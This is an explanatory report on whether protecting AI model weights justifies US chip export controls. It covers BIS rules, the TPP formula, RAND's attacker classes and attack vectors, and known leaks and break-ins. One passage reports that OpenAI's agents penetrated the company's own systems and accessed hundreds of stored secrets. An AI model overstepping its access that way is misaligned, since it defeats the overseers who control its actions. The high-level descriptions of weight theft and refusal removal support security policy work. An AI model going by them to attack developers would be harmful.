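# Protecting AI model weights and training facilities as a reason to restrict chip exports

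## What are model weights, training facilities and chip export controls?

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Officials have given several reasons, the best known of which is that a rival state could use the computing power for its military. Another is that AI models could be stolen. A data center full of these chips also stores models, which are sets of computer files that an intruder or a dishonest employee can copy. On this argument, the chips should go only to places where the operator can keep valuable models safe.

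### Model weights

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, converts text into numbers, runs those numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. Its weights are the stored numbers it multiplies by. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, defines weights in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) as numerical parameters that make the results of some operations count for more than others.

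Developers produce a model's weights by training it. They start with random numbers, have a computer predict the next fragment of a text, measure the error, and change every weight slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over an enormous body of text, which takes months and a great deal of money. The research organization RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It also cited an estimate that GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, a GPU-year being one AI chip running for a year. Both models date from 2023, and *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that computing demand for large models doubles every 6 to 10 months, so these figures are out of date.

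Copying the weights costs almost nothing by comparison. A model with one trillion weights, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized portable drive. A one-gigabit-per-second network connection would transfer it in about four and a half hours, and a connection ten times faster would take under half an hour. Developers often store weights in 8 or even 4 bits, which loses some accuracy but shrinks the model to one terabyte or half a terabyte.

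Someone who steals a copy of the weights doesn't need the training data, the failed experiments or the months of computing that produced them. RAND said a thief would need only two other things: the model's architecture (how its calculations are arranged) and enough computing power to run it. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them. It estimated that running the model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or $5 per million. A token is a fragment of a word, and a thousand tokens make about 750 words. Running a model can cost far less than that. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, cites an April 2026 benchmark of about nine cents per million tokens for GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly small model, on a chip that dates from 2022.

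Two terabytes is still a lot of data to steal, and RAND treated the size of the weights as an advantage for defenders. A large transfer is easier to notice or block than the leak of an architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

Protecting weights matters only for closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. Customers send text to the model over the internet and get text back, while the weights stay on machines run by the developer or its cloud provider. Other developers release open-weight models, such as GPT-OSS-120B, whose weights anyone can download. RAND noted that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

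### Training facilities

The chips in question are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers designed them to draw images, which takes many simple calculations at once. The same design also suits AI, because the core of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues write that Nvidia's data center chips have had special circuits for this multiplication, called tensor cores, since 2017, and that high-bandwidth memory beside the processor holds the weights and feeds them to it very quickly.

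A single chip has far too little memory for a frontier model, meaning a model about as capable as the best in existence. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and still common, has 80 gigabytes of memory. The two-terabyte model above would fill 25 H100s, with no memory left for computation. H100 servers commonly hold eight chips, so the model would need four servers. The chips must share the work and constantly pass results to one another, so the links between them matter nearly as much as the chips. Nvidia's link moves 900 gigabytes per second in and out of each H100, about seven times as fast as the standard computer connection on the same chip, and a separate network connects the servers.

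A training facility is this arrangement on a huge scale. In June 2025, Colossus, the computing fleet of Elon Musk's company xAI, had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 of the later H200s and 30,000 newer chips, according to the think tank IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). Such a site also has power and cooling equipment, and storage for the training data and for checkpoints, copies of the weights that engineers save at intervals in case a run fails. Technicians replace broken parts, administrators control the network, and guards protect the site. The model's developer may employ these people itself or rent the whole facility from a cloud company that employs them.

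Training changes the weights, while running a finished model (*inference*) only uses them. IFP explains that processor speed usually limits training, while memory speed usually limits inference, because the chips have to fetch the weights repeatedly as they produce text. An H100 can read through its entire memory about 40 times a second. Reading those 80 gigabytes once over the one-gigabit connection from the earlier example would take more than ten minutes. The weights therefore have to be in the memory of the machines that use them, and an operator cannot keep them somewhere safe and send them over as needed.

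The weights also have to be in usable form wherever the model runs. An operator can encrypt them on a disk or on their way through a network, but in practice an AI chip needs the decrypted numbers to calculate with. Nvidia built a partial remedy into the H100, a sealed-off area of the hardware that hides data from the rest of the machine while the chip works on it, but the weights inside that area are still decrypted. Every data center that runs a closed-weight model, in any country, therefore holds a complete working copy of it, even if the data center has only a few dozen chips and had no part in the training.

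### How US export control works

The legal basis for chip export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the president the power to regulate exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy, and directs that it be used mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology. The regulations apply both to exports from the United States and to later transfers abroad. A company may need permission to send a controlled chip on from Singapore to Vietnam (a "reexport") or to hand it to another company within Singapore (an "in-country transfer").

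BIS keeps a list of controlled items and assigns each type an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. The number determines which controls apply. Whether an export needs a license also depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use, so the same chip may need a license for one country but not for another. If a license is required, the exporter must apply to BIS unless the sale fits a license exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. In 2023, BIS created an exception for certain chips near the bottom of the controlled range, under which the exporter notifies the government instead of applying.

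The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announces in advance how it will treat license applications. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the license unless it finds a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. Case-by-case review falls between the two. Companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal. BIS therefore expected about 100 more applications a year when it moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China in January 2026, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

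The strictest rules apply to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (January 2025) listed 23 of them, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela. Export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, and the chip rules usually name Macau alongside the group. An exporter needs a license to supply advanced chips to a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

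Most of the chips never pass through the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H100 and H200. US law still covers them through the *foreign direct product rule*, under which an item made abroad falls under the EAR if its maker used certain US technology, software or equipment. Nearly all advanced chips meet that test because, as Gibson Dunn points out, most of the world's production depends on some American software or technology. Gibson Dunn thought that BIS's use of foreign direct product rules had arguably far exceeded its ability to enforce them. BIS nevertheless kept the worldwide scope of the version for advanced chips in its November 2026 rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

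### Total processing performance

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). The definition appears in the text of ECCN 3A090, as printed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. Bit length is the size in bits of the numbers being multiplied. The result is in effect the operations per second on the manufacturer's data sheet, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length. If a chip handles several sizes of number, the highest result counts.

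The H100's data sheet lists 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes *sparsity*, a shortcut that lets the chip skip zeros but works only if at least two of every four numbers are zero. BIS does not count the shortcut. Without it the rate halves to 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit figures give the same TPP, since the rate is 1,979 with sparsity and 989.5 without, and 989.5 × 16 is 15,832. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory, and BIS puts it below 21,000 TPP. That is consistent with 15,832 but not with the 31,664 that results from counting sparsity.

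A data center chip falls into the strictest category, 3A090.a, at a TPP of 4,800. It also does so at a TPP of only 1,600 if its *performance density*, the TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters, is 5.92 or more. The H100 is over both lines, at 3.3 times the higher and 9.9 times the lower. (IFP's statement that the H100 and H200 exceed the thresholds "by almost 10x" makes sense only against the lower one.)

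Adding up the TPP of all the chips in a data center also gives a rough measure of the center's total computing power. BIS's rule of November 2026 applies to data centers that supply more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 H100s' worth, to companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. The H100s and H200s at Colossus alone came to more than 3 billion TPP.

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

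The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first imposed these controls on October 7, 2022, requiring licenses to send advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment to China. BIS was concerned about what China's military and security services could do with the computing power. It pointed to China's supercomputers and its stated aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips, so within months Nvidia was selling China the A800 and H800, versions of its best products with slower connections between chips.

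A year later BIS closed that gap. According to the think tank CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, BIS had found that China could still buy chips that trained models nearly as well as the best. The new rule, set out in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the link-speed test and relied on TPP and performance density, which brought in the A800 and H800. It also added the headquarters test and extended the license requirement to the rest of Country Group D:5 and some other countries, with a presumption of denial for D:5 and Macau and a presumption of approval for most buyers elsewhere. Both rules controlled chips and the machines built around them. BIS did not add model weights to its list until the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which it never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026.

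## Why would protecting model weights be a reason to restrict chips?

People who defend chip restrictions on national security grounds often conflate two arguments. The *denial argument* is that a rival country without enough chips will have weaker AI and less of it, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, and so does running one for a large population. The *custody argument* is that a data center running a closed-weight model has a complete copy of it, so chips should go only to operators who can stop others from stealing that copy.

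Two hypothetical sales show how the denial and custody arguments differ. In the first, a company in Beijing wants 10,000 chips to train its own model. Under the denial argument, BIS should refuse because the buyer is from the rival country, but the custody argument gives no reason to refuse because there will be no American model in the building to steal. In the second, an American cloud company wants to put 10,000 chips in a friendly country and run a closed-weight American model for customers there. No Chinese company will own or rent the chips, so the denial argument gives no reason to object unless someone is likely to smuggle them out. Under the custody argument, BIS would still have many questions, such as who hires the technicians, who can log in to the servers, and what the local government can order the company to hand over.

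The arguments also lead to different rules. If the aim is denial, the number of chips matters most, and a few hundred that slip through do little harm. The number hardly matters for custody, because a thief who copies a model from four servers gets the same model they would get from a site with 100,000 chips. On custody grounds, BIS could approve a very large, well-guarded data center and refuse a small one with poor security.

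### The premises of the custody argument

The custody argument has four premises:

1. Frontier weights are valuable or dangerous in the wrong hands.
2. The weights have to be where the chips are.
3. A government has the most leverage over a foreign operator before the chips ship.
4. An export license can therefore carry security duties that no domestic law could impose abroad.

The claim that model weights are valuable is separate from the claim that they are dangerous. Weights are valuable to a thief because stealing them saves money and time. The think tank IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* puts the investment behind a frontier model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars. Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) uses the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would make it much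 cheaper for an outsider to recreate, obtain or use a model's capabilities. These include a trained model's weights and, in some cases, its training data and code.

Someone who steals a model's weights could use the model to cause harm. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the AI Diffusion Rule, gives the example of a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. Such a model could supply protocols and help with troubleshooting, allowing people without expertise to design and produce weapons cheaply. A developer can program its model to refuse these requests and can close the account of a customer who keeps making them, but it has no such control over a copy on someone else's machines.

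Both claims hold only if the stolen model is better than what the thief could download for free. BIS accepted this in the AI Diffusion Rule, which exempted any closed-weight model less powerful than the best open-weight ones. The value of stolen weights therefore depends roughly on how far the model is ahead of the best open-weight ones, and it falls as those catch up. The premise is also partly a forecast. RAND wrote in 2024 that protecting frontier models would become more important as they became more capable, and called for investment to start immediately in case that happened within a few years.

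Running a model requires loading its weights into the chips' memory, but plenty of chips never hold a secret model. A data center in Malaysia might be used to run open-weight models or recommend videos on a social network. A developer can also choose not to put its best model there. Chips abroad therefore make it possible for copies of secret weights to be held abroad, but the custody argument holds only if such copies are likely.

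Companies that serve customers around the world have a commercial reason to run finished models in many countries. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that a data center near its users can answer them faster and with lower bandwidth costs, while training depends far less on location. Training could stay at home more easily, though cheap energy, quick permits and Gulf investors' money are drawing some of it abroad too.

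The premise about leverage depends on timing. Before a sale, the operator has no chips and needs BIS's permission to get them. After delivery, the chips are in another country, under that country's laws, and BIS can do little except threaten to hold back the next shipment. It made that threat in November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gave data centers that already supplied large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The threat works on an operator that will want newer chips in a year or two, but it would not work on one that had all the chips it needed.

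This approach also works only while American technology is hard to replace. The research firm Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how BIS gained leverage in the AI Diffusion Rule by restricting chips worldwide and then lifting the restriction for operators that accepted strict tracking and reporting. In Rhodium Group's view, the rule also aimed to tie other countries to American AI infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative. If China does offer one, operators that dislike BIS's conditions can buy elsewhere, and BIS will have no say over their security.

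Brookings warns that a host country could gain leverage over American decisions once American companies have invested heavily in data centers there. Moving the data centers would be expensive, and the host could use that in a diplomatic dispute.

BIS can refuse to let a company in Abu Dhabi have chips until it promises to screen its staff, which Congress cannot simply order it to do. In October 2024, BIS used this power to set up the Data Center Validated End User program (Data Center VEU), which approves an operator in advance to receive chips without a license for each shipment. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) gives examples of what BIS could demand in return, including physical and digital security, a ban on access by people who work for certain countries or companies, and inspections by American officials. Such conditions can also apply in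 China. The January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip sales there requires the buyer to screen its customers to keep unauthorized ones from using the chips remotely.

An operator's promise to BIS is useful only to the extent that BIS can check it, and the operator still has to obey local law. Brookings points out that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change how they operate, and that even close allies' laws don't always fit American interests. A promise to BIS would not excuse a company from a local court's order to open its servers. This may be one reason BIS wanted assurances from the host government as well as from the operator.

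Training facilities face risks other than theft. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. The strikes cut the power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. Brookings uses the attack to argue that a host country cannot guarantee a data center's physical safety by agreement. That is a reason to care where the chips go, even if every copy of the weights is perfectly encrypted. Brookings asks which models and kinds of work can safely go to which countries, and on what conditions, rather than concluding that American companies should keep everything at home.

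### What a thief could do with only a few chips

Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them, so keeping chips from a rival could also reduce what it gains from theft. The size of this effect depends on what the thief wants to do, as a rough calculation shows.

Suppose a thief has stolen a model with one trillion weights and owns a single server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes of memory. The 16-bit version of the model is far too big to fit in that memory, but a 4-bit version takes 500 gigabytes and leaves 140 for conversations in progress.

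To produce one token, the chips do about two operations for every weight (a multiplication and an addition), so about two trillion operations for this model. The eight chips can do 15,832 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which sets a ceiling of about 7,900 tokens a second. Real servers fall well short of this because the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory and for each other. If the thief gets an eighth of that ceiling, the server will produce about 1,000 tokens a second when it handles many conversations at once, or 86 million tokens (about 65 million words) a day. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token and would run faster.

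This is enough for a small group. The server could run 50 copies of a hacking program around the clock, each writing 20 tokens a second. Someone who wanted advice on making a chemical weapon might need a few hundred thousand tokens, which is less than 1% of a day's output. The thief could also retrain the model slightly so that it stopped refusing such requests, which takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch.

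The same server would be far too small to serve a country's economy or army. If 100 million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, they would need a trillion tokens a day, or about 11,600 such servers with 93,000 H100s. The thief also couldn't use the server to train a successor to the stolen model. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on weights covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Eight H100s do about 7,900 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so they would need 400 years to reach 10^26, even if they ran at full speed the whole time.

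A shortage of chips therefore limits large-scale use of stolen weights but does little to prevent small-scale misuse. For a terrorist group with one server, the obstacle is stealing the weights, so the only real defense is to keep them from leaking.

The Chinese state, the thief that American officials worry about most, has far more than one server. Chinese companies bought A800s and H800s while the sales were legal, and they can also rent chips abroad. A data center just under the limit in BIS's November 2026 rule could supply them with about 750 H100s without a license. At the rate in the example, those chips would produce some 8 billion tokens a day, enough for 800,000 people using 10,000 tokens each. If a Chinese company with many chips stole a model better than its own, it could deploy the model widely almost at once.

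Stealing a model saves the most in training costs for a thief who is short of chips, so restrictions might make theft more tempting. Even so, the denial argument partly supports the custody argument, because a rival with fewer chips could do less with a stolen model.

### What reasons have governments given?

US officials have used both arguments since 2024, but have seldom spelled out the connection between them.

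In the Data Center VEU rule of October 2, 2024, BIS began with the case for denying advanced chips to foreign adversaries, which it said wanted them to develop AI for their armed forces. It cited a US intelligence assessment that China was pursuing AI for mass surveillance and intelligent weapons. But BIS also said that chips could go to "highly trusted environments" in some countries where exports required a license, for use in science and other beneficial work. Whether an environment was trusted depended largely on its security, so BIS asked applicants for their plans for cybersecurity, monitoring and staff access. It wanted inspections to guard against the "misuse and diversion of computing resources". The security measures would also help protect model weights, but BIS did not give weight theft as its reason for them.

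Three weeks later, on October 24, President Biden addressed theft directly in his memorandum. He warned that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" the results of American AI work, and that rivals had used research collaborations, investments, insiders and cyber espionage to get at American science. He also mentioned subtler methods, such as laws that make companies transfer technology or keep data inside a country. Such a law could bring valuable parts of an AI system onto foreign soil without any hacking.

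In the memorandum's section on foreign spying, Biden told agencies to review their intelligence priorities, find weak points in the AI supply chain, and consider whether foreign investors would gain access to critical technical artifacts. That section did not mention export licenses. Elsewhere, Biden wrote that AI development depended heavily on computing power and that the United States had to keep building the most advanced AI data centers. The memorandum does not combine these passages into a custody argument, though a reader could.

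BIS made the connection in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) summarizes the rule's strategy in three parts:

1. Require a license to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed-weight models, anywhere in the world.
2. Make exceptions for countries, buyers and quantities of chips that pose a fairly low risk of diversion or misuse.
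3. Impose security conditions in riskier places outside the United States where companies store advanced models or build large clusters of chips.

The third part turns the custody argument into a rule. BIS said in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) that the conditions would safeguard the storage of the most advanced models and reduce the risk of diversion. Countries and companies willing to accept the security measures would get access to American models and to the large clusters needed to train their own. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), from the think tank Carnegie Endowment, described the rule as an attempt to set "the export and security terms" for the AI market.

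Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, said in the same announcement that the rule also "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". This goes beyond asking foreign operators for better security, because it rules out some countries for frontier training facilities however well the operator guards them. The rule's limits on the share of chips that approved companies could put abroad served this aim. The goal of keeping chips from rivals could also justify such limits, since chips at home are harder for a rival to obtain, so the limits alone don't show which argument mattered more to the officials who wrote them.

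The November 2026 rule went back almost entirely to denial, meaning control over who uses the chips. BIS wrote that it wanted to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips to train advanced models. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the purpose as preventing companies from getting around the existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries.

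The one phrase in the rule that sounds like the custody argument is "algorithmic theft", which BIS listed as a threat alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. BIS was describing what a rival could do with advanced AI once it had the computing power. The fear is that a Chinese company or agency would rent chips, run a powerful model on them, and use the model to steal other people's algorithms. That is a reason to keep chips from the thief, whereas the custody argument requires that the data center receiving the chips will fail to protect the models inside it.

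A government can protect data centers on its own soil without controlling chips, because its laws already apply there. In September 2024, for example, the United Kingdom designated data centers as critical national infrastructure, the same category as energy and water. The government cited cyberattacks, IT outages and extreme weather, and spoke of protecting health and financial records. The designation was meant to make data centers in general more resilient and had no connection to chip exports.

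The United States had not done the same by June 2026. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the federal policy that sets security standards for vital systems did not designate data centers as critical infrastructure. As a result, no federal agency was responsible for studying new risks to them, working with the industry, or leading the response to an attack. An American company could therefore have to give BIS a detailed security plan for a data center abroad while no agency was responsible for protecting its data centers at home.

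## Who could steal model weights, and how?

The custody argument assumes that somebody wants to steal a model from a data center and is able to do it. In its 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND tried to work out who that could be. It sorted attackers into five classes according to the skill, staff, money and existing access behind an operation. Each class can do everything that the classes before it can:

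1. Amateurs, meaning hobbyist hackers and more experienced ones who attack at random.
2. Professional opportunists, such as skilled individuals, or capable groups that put only moderate effort into a target.
3. Crime syndicates and insiders, including famous criminal hacking groups, well-funded terrorist organizations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
4. The routine operations of the most capable states.
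5. The top-priority operations of those same states.

The classes describe operations, so one intelligence agency can fall into both the fourth and the fifth. Even the most advanced states seldom carry out operations in the fifth class, which require a dedicated team and tools built for a single target. The third class is the most varied. It includes disgruntled employees, who may have no hacking skill but don't need much because they already have a password and a key card.

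RAND cited three figures to show the scale of state hacking. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. The US Department of Defense budgeted at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020, and in 2023 the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. These figures don't measure how much effort any state would put into hacking an AI company. But a state can reuse the tools and access it has already developed, so one more attack costs it far less than it would cost a newcomer.

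### The 38 attack vectors

An attack vector is a means of getting closer to the weights. RAND listed 38 of them in nine groups:

| Group | Vectors | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized code | 4 | Exploits flaws in software, including flaws its maker has not found yet |
| Stolen credentials | 4 | Obtains passwords by trickery, guesswork or luck, or widens the access they give |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaks or secretly weakens the system that checks who may log in |
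| Bypassing security | 3 | Finds a wrong setting, a less protected copy or a less protected way in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Attacks the AI software, or reconstructs or imitates the model from its answers |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Intercepts communications, reads signals that equipment gives off, or reaches machines with no internet connection |
| Physical access | 7 | Gets at the building or the equipment, by stealth or by force |
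| Supply chain | 3 | Goes through a supplier's software, equipment or access to information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, blackmails or plants employees, or uses access that the organization has approved |

A new data center gives attackers more opportunities in almost every row of the table. It has its own staff, suppliers, locks and network settings, and if it runs a closed-weight model, it also has another copy of the weights. RAND counted an additional, less secure copy of sensitive data as a separate attack vector. A developer with excellent security at its headquarters could therefore have its model stolen from the least secure data center that runs it.

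Most of the listed attack vectors apply in any country, but some of the physical ones, such as a military takeover, depend much more on where the facility is.

### How RAND estimated who could do what

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six people from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats.

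RAND included an attack vector if it found evidence that attackers had used it successfully. Without such evidence, RAND included the vector only if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several testified that attackers had used it in cases that were not public.

The experts then helped score each vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high feasibility) for each class of attacker. The score was roughly the chance that a single operation would be able to carry out the attack, and willing to given the cost and risk. The hypothetical target was an average technology company with basic security. RAND showed the experts draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate in person. It chose scores roughly at the center of the experts' opinions and rejected any claim that documented attacks contradicted.

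Eight attack vectors scored 1 for the first three classes of attacker but higher for at least one of the two state classes. That leaves as many as 30 others that amateurs, criminals or insiders have some chance of using.

A vector counted as successful in these scores if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, so the scores are not the chances of a successful theft. If a theft takes three steps and the attacker has an even chance at each, the whole theft succeeds one time in eight. If ten groups try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 74%. The scores don't show how many steps a theft would take or how many groups would try.

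The experts mostly agreed about digital attacks and the less capable attackers. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers, spies and the two classes of state attackers. This is a problem for the custody argument, because those are the risks that worry a government deciding whether to allow chips into a foreign data center. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors, so some scores rest on few opinions. They agreed that nobody really knew how feasible the AI-specific attacks were.

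The experts did agree that insiders were a major risk. In 2026, AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, became possible insiders along with employees and contractors. This came after OpenAI's agents penetrated the company's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

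RAND thought its scores could easily be too low. Attackers probably use methods that defenders haven't discovered, and new tools keep making old attacks easier. The scores also describe what was feasible in 2024, before AI models became good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A small team with a current model may be able to carry out attacks that RAND's experts expected only from a larger team.

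### Known leaks, thefts and break-ins

As of early December 2026, no developer or government is known to have confirmed that a closed-weight frontier model's weights were stolen. The publicly known cases involve leaks by people who had permission to hold a copy of the weights, thefts of other secrets, and unauthorized use of a model.

By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model that had leaked permanently, and thought a second leak might also qualify. The first was Meta's LLaMA in March 2023. Meta was giving the weights to approved researchers, and someone posted a copy publicly online. The second was a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. In both cases, an outsider the developer trusted held the leaked copy, which is the situation the custody argument addresses. But neither company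 was guarding its models very closely, and both published the weights of other models around the same time.

The best-documented theft of AI secrets is by Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents from Google's network to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another. He promised potential investors an AI supercomputer based on modified copies of Google's designs. In December 2023, shortly before leaving Google, he downloaded the documents to his own computer.

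Ding took designs for a training facility. The documents described Google's AI chips, the network hardware that connects them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Justice Department did not list model weights among the stolen secrets. Two thousand pages might fill 20 megabytes, about a hundred-thousandth the size of the two-terabyte model in the earlier example, so his success is only weak evidence that an employee could copy weights unnoticed.

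A jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on January 29, 2026, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. His lawyers had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). On August 20 the judge threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, although the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

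Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Ding was sentenced on September 1 to one day less than a year, followed by two years of supervised release, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing. The US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reported that the US sanctioned five Chinese entities.

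After the August ruling, the Ding case is better evidence of what an employee can take than of what the Chinese state is doing. No export rule, including conditions on data centers abroad, would have prevented the theft, because Ding was an employee copying documents from Google's own network.

In April 2026 a small group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking abilities. They got in on the day the company announced its program for giving selected organizations access. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group guessed the model's online address with the help of information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training services. The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access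 when the news came out. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

The group could use the model but had no copy of it, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. The weak point was a supplier, one of the nine categories on RAND's list.

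In the other incident, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to look for ways into OpenAI, starting on July 23. They found a flaw connected to Discourse, an outside company's forum software. From there they got into an employee's ChatGPT account and eventually OpenAI's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). They reported the flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and paid the team $6,500. Private code isn't the same as weights, and developers can keep the two on separate systems. But the break-in shows that a small team with a publicly available model could reach a leading developer's private code.

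### Why the lack of a confirmed theft proves little

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice the theft. If it does notice, it has commercial reasons not to disclose it. A state that stole a model would probably also conceal the theft, use the model internally, and avoid releasing anything that resembled it too closely.

RAND wrote that most intrusions by the most persistent attackers, typically states, go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Studying only the known cases would make advanced attacks look rarer and harder to carry out than they are.

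The lack of public reports of a theft should change anyone's estimate only a little. As a made-up example, suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model, and a 20% chance that the public would have heard by now if one had. Hearing nothing should lower your estimate only to about 8%.

The lack of reported thefts could mean that thefts have stayed secret or that none have happened. The case for protecting weights therefore depends on the attackers' known abilities and motives, and on thefts of other secrets, rather than on any known theft of a frontier model.

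### Theft of training methods

A thief may want to learn how a developer makes its models rather than steal a finished one. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's work to these methods in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They define algorithmic insights as new techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new model architecture or a way to clean training data. They drew on 20 experts, many of whom took part in a workshop in May 2025, and listed 44 attack vectors.

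Their main point is that insights are harder to contain than weights. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Some insights are very small. The central idea of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The experts rated such leaks as highly feasible for every class of attacker, because employees can give away an insight without meaning to.

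A thief can use stolen weights immediately. A stolen algorithmic insight is useful only once someone trains or runs a model with it, but it can improve every model the thief makes later. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold gain per year. At that rate, a developer that stole a full year of progress it would not otherwise have made could train an equally good model with about a third of the chips.

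Stealing insights can help make up for a shortage of chips, which weakens the denial argument. But a thief still needs enough chips, data and engineers to use what it has stolen. One server is enough to misuse stolen weights on a small scale, while a new method for training frontier models is of little direct use without a training facility, though the thief could sell the method to someone who has one. Chip restrictions therefore do more to limit the damage from stolen training methods than from stolen weights.

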